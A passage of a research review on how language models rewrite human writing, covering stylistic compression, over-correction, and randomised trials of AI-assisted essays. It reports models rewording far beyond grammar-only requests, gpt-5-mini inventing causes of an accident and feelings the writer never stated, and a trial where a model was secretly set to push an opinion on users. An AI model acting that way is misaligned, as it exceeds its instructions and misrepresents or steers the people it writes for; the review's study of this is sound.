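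Van Nuenen compared the stories' variance on 58 features of style, including the 13 markers. When told simply to "improve" the stories, Claude reduced the variance of 78 per cent of the features, Gemini 74 per cent and GPT-5.4 60 per cent. For Claude, the median reduction was 26 per cent. With all the features combined, the stories' average distance from their common centre fell by only 9 per cent.

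Asking Claude to preserve the author's voice made the average shift smaller but reduced the differences between writers further. The share of features with reduced variance rose to 95 per cent, and the average distance from the centre fell by 16 per cent, compared with 9 per cent without the instruction. The instruction had little effect on this compression with GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

Claude may have a default personal voice that it partly imposes on every writer's text. The short, confiding lines it added to the story about messaging a stranger would fit this explanation. Van Nuenen suggests that the instruction makes the model focus on features of voice, which it then "corrects", but calls this speculative. Length may also contribute, because rates vary less by chance in longer texts. If Claude lengthened the stories, some of the variance would have disappeared without any change in style.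 Measuring samples of equal length would test this.

Compression, the reduced distance from the centre, is probably not the main reason so few rewrites could be matched to their sources. On the seven summary numbers described earlier, the nearest story was the rewrite's own source for 43 of GPT-5.4's 300 rewrites, 5 of Claude's and 3 of Gemini's, where chance would give one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini had the same effect size for compression (*d* = 0.22). They differed much more in how far they moved the stories, with mean effects of 0.60 and 1.45, and a large shift in a common direction can be enough to make this kind of matching fail.

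GPT-5.4 changed the markers least but made the wording most predictable. Van Nuenen measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text's words more easily. The stories averaged 22.8 before editing. GPT-5.4's versions averaged 17.7, Claude's 20.7 and Gemini's 21.8.

### Variance in older experiments

Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting by language models compresses the variation in complexity among texts. They used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. They gave each text a complexity score that averages five measures: the type-token ratio, the number of words that occur only once, two other measures of how varied the vocabulary is, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. Then they compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting.

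Each model received two main instructions. One was to rephrase the text. The other was to use the best syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions, which permits far more than correcting errors. The table shows the change in variance, calculated from the values in the paper.

| Model and instruction | Research abstracts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
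| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B, grammar | +23% (*p* = 0.066) | −24% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 21 to 50 per cent for the significant reductions, but Gemini Pro's reduction of 18 per cent was also significant. Two of the 12 results were not significant reductions. Gemini Pro's reduction for rephrased stories could be due to chance, and Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when asked to improve their grammar. The *p*-value leaves some doubt about that increase, but the paper's confidence interval for the ratio of the variances excludes 1, the value that would mean no change.

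The supplement, which covers student essays, Facebook posts, speeches in Congress and reactions to news stories, contains more exceptions. Of the 24 combinations of collection, model and instruction, 13 show a significant reduction in variance and five an increase. Variance fell most in the speeches, where all six reductions were significant and the largest was 58 per cent. None of the six tests on reactions to news showed a significant reduction. GPT-3.5 also increased the variance of Facebook posts when asked for plain language, more natural English or better readability.

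The paper describes compression as a systematic property of rewriting that doesn't depend on the exact prompt. Its results support the weaker claim that these models usually made texts more alike in complexity, by an amount that depended heavily on the text and the instruction. Changes in length could also explain some of the reduction in variation, because length affects both the type-token ratio and the number of words used once. If a model rewrote long and short stories to more similar lengths, these measures would vary less even if the writing were otherwise just as diverse.

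The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, but the models it tested are also old. GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, Gemini Pro came out in 2023, and Llama 3 in 2024. The paper's percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current models. Van Nuenen's results are better evidence that a tendency toward compression persists, though they are based on one kind of text and different measures.

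### Predicting the author's traits

The classifiers that Sourati and colleagues trained to predict authors' traits did worse on rewritten texts. The last column of the table gives the fall in F1 as a share of the original score's lead over a random baseline.

| Trait | F1, original texts | F1, rewritten texts | Random baseline | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
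| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The reported average fall was about 6 percentage points. Because the classifiers weren't much better than chance to begin with, a fall of that size removed a third to a half of their advantage over chance for most traits and nearly all of it for age. However, classifiers predicted one of the moral values, concern about care and harm, better from the rewritten texts.

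After rewriting, the classifiers erred in consistent directions, more often labelling authors as older, male, Democratic and strongly concerned with morality. They also judged authors to be more open and agreeable, less extraverted and mostly less empathetic than the authors' own questionnaires indicated. The shifts toward older age groups and Democrats were among the largest.

Since the classifiers were trained only on original texts, a uniform shift in style could explain many of their errors on edited texts. Even edits that make writers' styles more similar needn't remove information about who wrote each text. If a model exactly halved the gap between each writer's contraction rate and 3 per 100 words, a classifier trained on edited texts could tell the writers apart as well as before. Information is lost when the edited values also deviate unpredictably from this pattern.

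The direction of the errors matters to anyone who applies an existing classifier to texts that a model may have edited. It is less clear how far the pattern extends to other texts, because the results for age, gender and party all come from speeches by 710 members of Congress, in a record that begins in the 1870s. A model that modernises an old speech may change the party a classifier infers for the speaker, for reasons that have little to do with how the model would edit an email today.

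### Later tests and ways to preserve voice

*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) tests how well software can identify the author of blog posts and emails after an AI assistant has rewritten them. The software's accuracy approached 100 per cent when it had several original messages by the same person, but levelled off at about 50 per cent with rewritten ones.

The changes must be consistent across a person's messages, because purely random variation would have averaged out over more messages. *The Assistant Erased You* also reports that asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice restored some surface features but little of the deeper pattern that a learned style embedding detects. Van Nuenen also found that such an instruction helps only partly.

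The same study includes a baseline that van Nuenen's lacks, a grammar corrector that doesn't generate new text. On a measure based on the LUAR embedding, the corrector removed 15 points of the authorship signal, while the assistant's rewriting removed 66.5. Correcting errors therefore explains only a small part of the loss from the assistant's rewriting.

A lighter instruction can preserve much more of a writer's style. *ECHO* (2026), a study of whether software can link anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers, compared two kinds of rewriting. Reviews edited for grammar and clarity, with most of the wording kept, had a style similarity of 0.92 to the originals, compared with 0.59 for reviews paraphrased into neutral academic English. The greater loss isn't a distortion, because the model was told to use a neutral style, but the difference suggests that writers who want to keep their voice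 should request only the changes they need.

Another approach is to give the system information about the author's style instead of only asking it to preserve that style. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tests one such system, SEAMS. Twenty-four students compared pairs of rewrites and chose the one that sounded more like the original's author. They preferred SEAMS to each of three other methods. This shows that its rewrites sounded more like the author than the alternatives did, but they may still not have sounded much like the author. The students also saw only one original post at a time, so they couldn't know the author's usual habits. SEAMS is designed to make authors harder for software to identify, so a rewrite that satisfies readers may still lose habits that a classifier would detect.

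Writers can also repair the text themselves. When participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues edited drafts written by a model, the edited drafts varied more in style than the model's but less than what the participants wrote unaided.

### Licensed changes and the missing human editor

Van Nuenen's instructions permit many of the changes he measured. Someone who asks a model to improve a story probably wants fewer repeated words and better punctuation. One of the sources is a breathless account of a breakup that runs several thoughts together, so adding commas to it is reasonable. GPT-5.4 also changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", which is harder to justify, but both edits count toward the same average effect. The voice instruction is a stricter test because it rules out more of the changes, so the effect of 0.76 that remains under it is better evidence of distortion.

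No person edited the same stories, so there is no way to tell how much of the 0.76 is specific to models. A copy editor asked to improve a transcript would probably also remove some repetition, add commas and write out "gonna". The agreement between three companies' models doesn't resolve this, because all three may have learned the same conventions from edited prose. Sourati and colleagues also had no human edits for comparison, but Abdulhai and colleagues did for their student essays.

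## Comparing model edits with human edits of the same text

Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars. The people who wrote the essays had already revised them, so each original has a human edit and several model edits. Comparing these edits can show whether models change more than people do, and whether they shift different essays in the same direction.

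### The essays and the instructions

Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022) collected the essays for *ArgRewrite V.2* from 86 people at two universities in Pittsburgh. Most were students, and 80 per cent were native speakers of English. Everyone read the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars and then wrote an opinion piece for or against them. A few days later, each writer received personal feedback from an expert on content and organisation as well as language, and spent about an hour revising the draft. The average essay grew from 516 to 568 words.

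Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021. At least one may be older, since it refers to the recent death of a woman hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona, which happened in March 2018. Either way, the students wrote them before ChatGPT existed.

The models were gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and Claude Haiku, all smaller and cheaper than their makers' flagship models at the time. The plots label the third model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the sample essays label it Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released about a year later. Each model revised the first drafts under five instructions, both with and without the expert's feedback.

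| Name of the edit | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| General | Revise the essay |
| Completion | Treat the draft as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth |

The "minimal" edit is misnamed, because its prompt in the appendix asks for a rewrite and limits only the length, while the main text describes it as making only necessary corrections. The grammar edit is therefore the only one of the five that tests whether a model can leave most of a text alone.

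### Measuring the change in vocabulary

To compare vocabulary, Abdulhai and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the word counts of two drafts. Let *p* be a word's share of the source text, *q* its share of the edited text, and *m* the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where each sum runs over all the words. Identical word counts give 0, and texts with no words in common give 1.

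Suppose a model replaces 20 different words in a 100-word text with 20 new ones. Each lost word has *p* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.005, so log₂(*p*/*m*) is 1 and the word adds 0.005 to the total. The 20 lost words add 0.10, the 20 new ones add another 0.10, and the words that stayed add nothing. The JSD is 0.20, which equals the share of the text that the model replaced.

Some software returns the square root of the JSD, which would be about 0.45 here. The axis in the paper's plots is labeled "JSD", but each average is labeled "mean distance", and "distance" usually refers to the square root, so it is unclear which scale the plots use. The order of the results is the same on both scales, but doubling the distance quadruples the divergence.

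Because the measure ignores word order, swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in a sentence gives a JSD of 0 even if it reverses the argument.

### How much the models and the students changed

The figures below compare each revised draft with the first draft.

| Measure | Students | Models, general edit | Models, "minimal" edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary divergence | about 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.48 for Claude, higher for gpt-5-mini | 0.57 to 0.62 |
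| Pronouns | usually within 5% | −40% to −60% | −31% to −56% |
| Adjectives | usually within 5% | +57% to +90% | +40% to +87% |
| Positive words | usually within 5% | +37% to +54% | not given |
| Negative words | usually within 5% | +24% to +38% | not given |

The ranges for "minimal" divergence come from the edits made with feedback. For general edits, Abdulhai and colleagues found that gpt-5-mini's divergence was nearly three times the students'. They also say in their introduction that models roughly doubled the use of positive and negative language, but the increases they report for general edits are much smaller.

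Models kept far fewer pronouns than students did when revising. A student who wrote 50 pronouns in an essay would typically have 48 to 52 after revising it, if the length stayed the same, while a model making a general edit would leave 20 to 30. Models also raised the essays' scores for analytical language, but this is hardly separate evidence, because LIWC, the word-counting program that produced the scores, calculates them partly from how rarely a text uses pronouns.

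These results are good evidence that the three models change an author's voice more than the author does when revising. But a general edit permits a lot of rewording, and the "minimal" prompt practically requires it, so the grammar edits are the main evidence on whether the changes are distortions.

### What the feedback did to the grammar edits

An instruction to revise for grammar conflicts with an expert's advice to develop the argument, so a model that gets both may change the content because it is following the advice. The edits made without feedback avoid this problem, and in those the models changed the text much less.

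| Edit | Claude Haiku | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, with feedback | 0.320 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
| Grammar, without feedback | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.284 |

Removing the feedback reduced the divergence in vocabulary by a third to two-fifths. It also reduced the changes in grammar. On the plots of grammar edits, the scale for decreases in each part of speech stops at about 10 per cent without feedback, compared with 40 per cent with it.

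The embeddings show the same pattern. For edits without feedback, the MiniLM plots give gpt-5-mini a shift of 0.051 when it corrects grammar and 0.240 when it makes "minimal" edits. The shifts for gemini-2.5-flash are 0.039 and 0.347. So a model asked only to correct grammar stays fairly close to the source, and much of the paper's evidence of large shifts comes from broader requests.

The sample essays also suggest that the feedback caused some of the added content. One student argued against self-driving cars partly because hackers might attack them. When revising the essay, the student explained what a hacker could do, and gpt-5-mini's grammar edit of the first draft adds a similar explanation at the same point. In another essay, which supports the cars, the student's revision adds that some drivers fear malfunctions, and the model's grammar edit adds fears about software failures, hacking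 and lost jobs. The experts probably asked both students for this material, and the model supplied it even though its main instruction was about grammar.

But the students had the same feedback and were free to change anything, and they still replaced fewer words than the models did in their grammar edits. If the feedback alone explained the models' changes, the students should have changed at least as much. This shows that the models went beyond the experts' advice and reworded sentences it gave them no reason to touch. For example, the first of these two essays opens by saying that not having to pay attention while driving "is cool". The student kept the phrase, but the grammar edit changed it to "sounds appealing".

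The reply is weaker for the "minimal" edits, because the models were told to rewrite the essays. It also doesn't fully apply to the grammar edits without feedback, which diverged by 0.19 to 0.28, about as much as the students' edits. That is still a lot for a grammar correction, since the students were adding arguments and whole paragraphs. But the comparison can't show how much of the divergence was excessive, because nobody corrected only the grammar of these essays by hand.

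The students' edits produced small shifts, but they could still change the argument. One student's first draft was fairly balanced and said the writer would not buy a self-driving car. The revision keeps most of the original sentences word for word, but adds that society should not popularise the cars at all, along with new paragraphs on inattention and lost jobs. gpt-5-mini's grammar edit of the same draft rewords far more sentences but stays closer to the original position. A measure that mostly follows wording would wrongly rank the model's edit as the larger change in argument.

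### Testing for a common direction

Abdulhai and colleagues also claim that models shift essays in a common direction while people shift them in many. A researcher can test this with the arrows from the embeddings of the source texts to those of the edited texts. Dividing each arrow by its own length turns it into a unit vector *u*, so that a heavily edited essay doesn't count for more than a lightly edited one. The length of the average unit vector is

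*R* = ‖*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ‖ / *n*

If all the arrows point the same way, *R* is 1. For three arrows in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), the average is (0.8, −0.07) and *R* is about 0.80.

*R* is usually above zero even for unrelated directions, because a limited number of arrows generally don't cancel perfectly. The squared length of their sum is *n* plus the cosines between all the arrows, with each pair counted twice. For unrelated directions these cosines average zero, so the sum is about √*n* long and *R* is about 1/√*n*, or 0.11 for 86 essays.

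*R* also gives the average cosine between two different essays' arrows, which is (*nR*² − 1) / (*n* − 1). For 86 essays, an *R* of 0.6 would mean an average cosine of 0.35, so the arrows would clearly tend to point in a common direction but still vary a lot.

To check whether a value above 0.11 could be due to chance, the researcher can reverse each arrow with probability one half, recalculate *R*, and repeat several thousand times. If the real *R* is higher than nearly all of these values, the essays share a direction. This test is better than relying on 0.11 alone because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes high values of *R* more likely by chance.

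*R* should also be calculated for the students' revisions. All the experts used similar criteria, so their feedback might have moved every essay in a similar way. If the models' average arrow points in nearly the same direction as the students', the shared direction probably comes from the task. *R* doesn't measure the amount of change, so it should be reported with the average length of the arrows. Grammar edits could have a high *R* even if they change the essays too little to matter.

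### What a two-dimensional plot shows

Abdulhai and colleagues use plots to argue that the models' edits share a common direction, and don't report *R*. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and plotted each essay along the first two of these directions. The arrows for the students' edits are short and point in many directions, while those for the models' edits are long and roughly parallel.

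A plot shows things that a single number can't, such as whether a few unusual essays produce the whole effect. It can also support the claim that models moved essays into a region with no human essays, because two groups of points that don't overlap in the plot don't overlap in the full space either.

But a plot can exaggerate the contrast between models and people. MiniLM describes each text with 384 numbers, and the plot shows only two combinations of them. If the researchers fit the axes to human and model drafts together, and the models' edits are the largest source of variation, PCA will place an axis along those edits, so the models' arrows will keep most of their length. An arrow in a random direction would keep only about √(2/384), or 7 per cent, of its length. Essays on one topic vary in far fewer than 384 independent directions, so the real loss would be smaller, but the students'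 revisions would still look shorter than they are. Calculating *R* and the arrows' lengths from all 384 numbers avoids the problem.

### Does a common direction mean a changed opinion?

Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the arrows' common direction as a move toward support for self-driving cars, but it could instead reflect a move toward formal writing. The models cut pronouns by around half in general edits and used many more adjectives, and changes like these shift a text's embedding even if every claim stays the same.

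Because all 86 essays are about self-driving cars, it is hard to tell from the data whether the models' arrows represent a change in style or growing support for the cars. If edits of essays on other topics had the same average arrow, it would probably represent style. Even with one topic, calculating the direction from the average essay against the cars to the average essay for them would help. If the models' arrows represent growing support, they should point partly in that direction.

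gpt-5-mini's edits of three sample essays all move them toward cautious approval with regulation. The grammar edit of the essay against the cars limits its conclusion to "the near term" and adds a call for continued testing. The grammar edit of the essay in favour adds new objections, and the general edit of the balanced but wary essay adds support for continued development. The opponent becomes less opposed and the supporter less enthusiastic. If this were typical, the essays' positions would be moving in opposite directions, and the common direction in the plots would have to come from something else, such as style. Three essays are too few to establish this, and the feedback may have asked for counterarguments, but these edits don't suggest a uniform drift toward support.

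The samples also contain changes that no feedback could justify. The wary essay opens with a car accident that injured friends of the student's roommate. The only cause the student mentions is a windy and slippery road. gpt-5-mini's general edit adds impaired judgement and a lapse of attention as partial causes. Its "minimal" edit adds "That accident has haunted me", a feeling the student never mentioned. Even a request for a full rewrite doesn't give the model permission to invent facts about an accident or about the writer's feelings.

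The paper's claim that models frequently change a writer's conclusion is supported by examples, such as the grammar edit that left the self-driving-car essay contradicting itself, but not by a count. The stance labels from the randomised trial would have allowed a count for both the models' edits and the students' own revisions. If a model reversed the conclusion in five of the 86 essays, the estimated rate would be about 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13 per cent.

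Kashefi and colleagues also provide a more detailed method, in which trained annotators labeled the purpose of each change the students made, using categories such as "claim", "evidence", "rebuttal", "word usage" and "grammar". Applying the same labels to the models' edits, without telling the annotators who made them, would show whether models change more claims than students do or mainly reword existing claims.

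### Over-correction in grammar editing

Research on grammatical error correction uses reference edits, which the essay study lacks. People correct only the errors in a text, and researchers compare a system's edits with theirs. A system over-corrects when it changes something that was already correct.

The score depends on two quantities. Precision is the share of the system's edits that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference edits that the system made. The usual summary is

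*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

which gives more weight to precision. As *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* explains, the standard benchmarks treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. The more familiar *F*₁ weights the two equally. Here are two invented systems correcting a text with ten errors.

| System | Edits | Matches | Precision | Recall | *F*₁ | *F*₀.₅ |
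|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Heavy-handed | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The heavy-handed system fixes nearly twice as many errors as the cautious one but also makes 11 other changes. The two systems score about equally on *F*₁, while the cautious one scores clearly higher on *F*₀.₅.

A low score still doesn't prove that a system distorted the text. Some of the 11 extra edits may be valid corrections that the human annotator made differently. An unnecessary comma and a deleted "perhaps" also lower the score equally, and the score doesn't measure whether the extra edits go in a consistent direction. A researcher testing for distortion would need to sort the unmatched edits by type. Including some error-free sentences also helps, because any change to them is an over-correction.

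Studies from 2025 and 2026 still describe over-correction as a problem for language models. Goto and colleagues summarise earlier findings that the models edit well for fluency but struggle to correct only errors. According to *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, models simply asked to correct grammatical errors tend to swap synonyms, polish the style and rephrase clauses in correct text. The paper suggests this happens partly because the request states a goal without saying which edits are acceptable. If so, users could reduce the problem by listing what the model may change, such as spelling, punctuation and agreement.

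Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, can also help. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* reports good results from fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 on carefully prepared data. Developers of grammar checkers can do this, but few people who use a chatbot to edit an email will.

This research makes it more plausible that language models generally reword text as they did in the essay study. However, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* bases its description on studies from 2023, so it is weak evidence about how often the newest models over-correct. The standard English benchmarks also use texts by people learning the language. A model might edit a fluent writer's text differently, since it contains fewer errors and awkward sentences.

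### Comparisons with professional editors

Abdulhai and colleagues cite a handbook for copy editors to support the view that good editing makes small, targeted changes. But in their study the essay writers edited their own work, and a professional might have changed more. The comparison of professional editors with ChatGPT, described earlier, used only four letters, which is too few to show what usually happens.

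*Beemo* (2024) compares expert editors with language models on a larger scale, though the texts they edited were written by language models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both edited more extensively than their prompts specified, and the amount of editing varied more than it did among the experts. Prompt wording strongly affected how well the models kept to the specified range.

Editors probably edit machine-written text more heavily than a person's own writing. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), several writers said that text from a model often needed more extensive editing, for example to remove strange metaphors or an impersonal tone. But a language model may change less in a text that already resembles its own output. If so, the gap between models and professional editors would be wider for human writing than it was in *Beemo*.

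## Randomised trials with writers and readers

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the instruction and analysed whatever the model returned. People who use a model for their own writing word the instruction themselves, reject some of the output, paste in a sentence or two and rewrite others. A randomised trial includes the effects of these choices. Researchers randomly assign people to write with or without a model, then compare the finished texts.

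The drawback is that a trial often has no source text. Someone who starts by asking a model for ideas never writes the version she would have written alone, so researchers have to compare her text with those of the group without a model. Differences between writers then no longer cancel out, as they do when a text is compared with its own rewrite, so a trial needs many more writers than a rewriting experiment needs texts.

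### A hundred essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" One group of 45 could not use a language model or the internet. The other 55 people could use OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, however they liked.

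Twelve of them refused to let the model write any of their essay. Some asked it for arguments or for comments on a draft, and others had it write most of the text. Twenty-eight people estimated that the model had written less than 40 per cent of their essay, and the chat transcripts supported this. The researchers classed them as light users and the other 27 as heavy users.

Heavy users wrote neutral essays 68.9 per cent more often, in relative terms, than the group that had no model. Essays written with the model had about half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives. They also relied more on statistics and expert opinion and less on personal experience.

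Heavy users felt a loss of voice but were not significantly less satisfied, though the trial could have missed a moderate gap in satisfaction between the two groups. With 45 people in one group and 27 in the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about half a standard deviation on either side of the estimate.

### Do the numbers fit together?

A *t*-test divides the difference between two means by its standard error. The number in brackets after the *t*, the degrees of freedom, is normally the total number of people in the two groups minus 2. With 45 people who had no model and 27 heavy users, it should be 70. The paper gives 69 throughout, so one person is probably missing from the tests. A comparison of all 100 people would have 98 degrees of freedom.

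The *p*-values mostly agree with the test statistics. For the difference in neutral essays, *t*(69) = −2.439 gives *p* = 0.017, as in the figure caption. The main text gives *p* < 0.036, which is true but an odd threshold, and may be left over from an earlier analysis. The signs of the *t* statistics are less consistent. Heavy users are reported to have cited both experts and statistics more often, but *t* is −2.78 for experts and +4.82 for statistics. One test probably had the groups in the opposite order.

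The 68.9 per cent figure is also hard to reproduce. If groups of 45 and 27 contain the same number of neutral essays, the relative increase is 66.7 per cent, and the next possible value is 73.1 per cent. Leaving out one person from either group doesn't produce 68.9 per cent. The researchers may have averaged several runs of the model that labelled the essays, or excluded a few essays from this analysis. A table of counts would have resolved these small discrepancies.

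### Sorting people after assignment

The larger problem is that heavy users chose to rely on the model, so comparing them with the group without a model isn't a randomised comparison. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may leave more of the essay to the model, but might have written a neutral essay without it.

Suppose that the model has no effect on anyone's stance, and that 40 per cent of people would write a neutral essay with or without it. The results could still look like this:

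| Group | Essays | Neutral | Share neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| Model available | 55 | 22 | 40% |
| Heavy users within that group | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| Light users within that group | 28 | 4 | 14% |

Comparing the heavy users with the first group gives a relative increase of 67 per cent, almost the published figure, even though the model changed nothing. The example assumes that undecided people are much more likely than others to become heavy users. One check is to compare the light users with the people without a model. If selection is the only explanation, the light users must be less neutral, because light and heavy users together must be as neutral on average as the people without a model.

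Abdulhai and colleagues decided how to separate heavy users from the other group before analysing the results, so they couldn't choose whichever cutoff gave the largest effect. But this doesn't make the two groups comparable.

### Comparing the groups as assigned

The fair comparison is between all 55 people who could use the model, whether or not they did, and all 45 who couldn't. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It estimates the effect of giving people access to a model. If some people ignore the model, this effect is smaller than the effect of using it.

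The published tests compare only the heavy users with the group without a model, but they allow a rough estimate of the difference for all 55 people. Light users rated their essays much as people without a model did. If the average ratings of these two groups were the same, the difference for all 55 is 27/55, or about half, of the difference for heavy users. The gap in voice then falls from 1.4 standard deviations to about 0.6, after allowing for the wider spread of ratings in a mixed group, and the gap in creativity falls from 0.5 to about 0.25.

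With groups of 45 and 55, a difference must be at least about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the groups were compared as assigned, the loss of voice would therefore probably still be significant, but the loss of creativity would not. For the increase in neutral essays, the reported *t* corresponds to a *d* of about 0.6 among heavy users. If light users were neutral as often as people without a model, *d* would be about 0.3 for everyone with access, which is too small to be significant. The trial is fairly good evidence that access to this model made people feel that their essays were less their own, but only suggestive evidence that it changed the essays' conclusions.

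### Estimating the effect on actual users

Researchers can also estimate how the model affects the people who choose to use it, without comparing them directly with the other group:

effect on users = difference between groups as assigned / difference in the share who used the model

Suppose a trial has 200 writers, and half of them get access to a model.

| Group | Writers | Neutral essays |
|---|---|---|
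| No access | 100 | 30 |
| Access | 100 | 45 |
| Access, used the model | 60 | 36 |
| Access, didn't use it | 40 | 9 |

The share of neutral essays is 15 percentage points higher in the group with access to the model. Since 60 per cent of that group used it and nobody in the other group did, the estimated effect on users is 15 / 0.60 = 25 percentage points.

Because assignment was random, the group without access should also contain about 40 people who would have ignored the model, and they should write about nine neutral essays. The remaining 21 neutral essays then come from the 60 people who would have used it, a share of 35 per cent. Among the actual users the share is 60 per cent, so the effect is 25 points. Comparing the users with the whole group without access would give 30 points, which is too high because people who were more inclined to write neutral essays were also more likely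 to use the model.

Dividing by 0.60 also widens the confidence interval. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 28 points for the difference between the groups as assigned, and from about 3 to 47 points for the effect on users.

The method, which economists call instrumental variables, assumes that access has no effect on people who don't use the model. Abdulhai and colleagues' trial would break this assumption if "use" meant heavy use, because light users also took ideas or wording from the model. One asked it for arguments that money leads to happiness and built an essay around them. Another asked for comments on a draft and began the finished essay with two sentences exactly as the model had rewritten them. Counting any use would be safer, but researchers couldn't then estimate the effect of heavy use separately.

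A trial designed for that purpose would randomise how people use the model. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026) does this in a study of reasoning. Participants first write a short essay unaided, which gives each person a baseline score. They then write an essay on banning cars from city centres or on the four-day week, using one of three randomly assigned ways of working with AI. To test distortion, a similar trial could compare people who must write their own draft first with people who start from the model's draft.

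### Repairing a model's draft

Baumler and colleagues tested how well writers can fix a draft that is in the wrong voice. In their study, described earlier, people edited a model's drafts and also wrote texts alone. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting the data. Each participant chose six kinds of personal writing from a list of eight and made up some details to include, such as where a couple met. OpenAI's o4-mini turned these details into drafts for some of the tasks, and participants spent at least two minutes editing each draft.

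The main results are in Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size. The similarities come from LUAR, the style embedding described earlier.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unassisted texts, after editing minus before | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Similarity to model text, after editing minus before | −0.41 | −0.44 to −0.39 |
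| Edited text's similarity to unassisted texts minus its similarity to model text | −1.43 | −1.55 to −1.32 |
| Writers' ratings of how well a text captures their style, edited minus unassisted | 0.01 | −0.17 to 0.19 |

After editing, the texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the writers' own. A second style embedding gave −2.30 instead of −1.43, so the direction of this result is more certain than its size. Some intervals also look too narrow for a study of 81 people, especially the one around −0.41. The calculation probably treats each comparison between an edited text and a model text as a separate observation, although many involve the same writer.

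Baumler and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded those who didn't finish or never edited any draft. Excluding them is less damaging than sorting people in the trial on money and happiness, because every participant worked both with and without the model. But 0.55 is therefore the effect of editing among people who edit. Anyone who accepts every draft unchanged has a shift of zero, so the average for all users would be lower.

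### Felt and measured authenticity

The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that writers thought the edited drafts captured their style as well as the texts they had written alone. The interval rules out all but a small difference. Their judgements weren't arbitrary, since they rated the edited drafts well above the unedited ones (*g* = 0.56). But the correlation between their ratings and the measured similarity was only 0.24, so each accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

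Writers may miss some traces of the model. Some participants removed em dashes and words like "dive", which many people associate with language models, and a writer who has removed these obvious signs may think none remain. LUAR may also detect habits that the writers don't care about. Its comparison is imperfect too, because each person's unassisted texts were for different tasks from the edited drafts, and a person may write apologies differently from wedding vows.

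The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial felt a large loss of voice, whereas the writers in Baumler and colleagues' study felt none. We can't tell why from these studies, because their tasks and participants differed. But Baumler and colleagues had asked people to make the drafts sound like themselves and excluded those who never tried. Revising a draft may make people feel that they wrote it sooner than it brings back their writing habits.

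Participants were much more willing to use a text that they felt was in their style (*r* = 0.77), and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft in future when personal style was important. An author's approval is therefore good evidence that she finds an edit acceptable, but weak evidence that it left her style unchanged. Baumler and colleagues didn't test readers, so their study doesn't show whether her friends would notice a change.

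### Changed text or changed opinion?

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that essays written with the model fail to convey the writers' actual opinions. However, before the task they asked participants about their writing habits and attitudes to AI, not about their views on money and happiness. A neutral essay might misrepresent a writer who has a firm view, or accurately express the view of someone who was undecided or whom the model persuaded. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure writers' opinions separately from the text.

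Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran a randomised trial with GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw the model's suggestions for continuing their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Other people then judged the opinion in each sentence, and the writers answered a survey about their own views.

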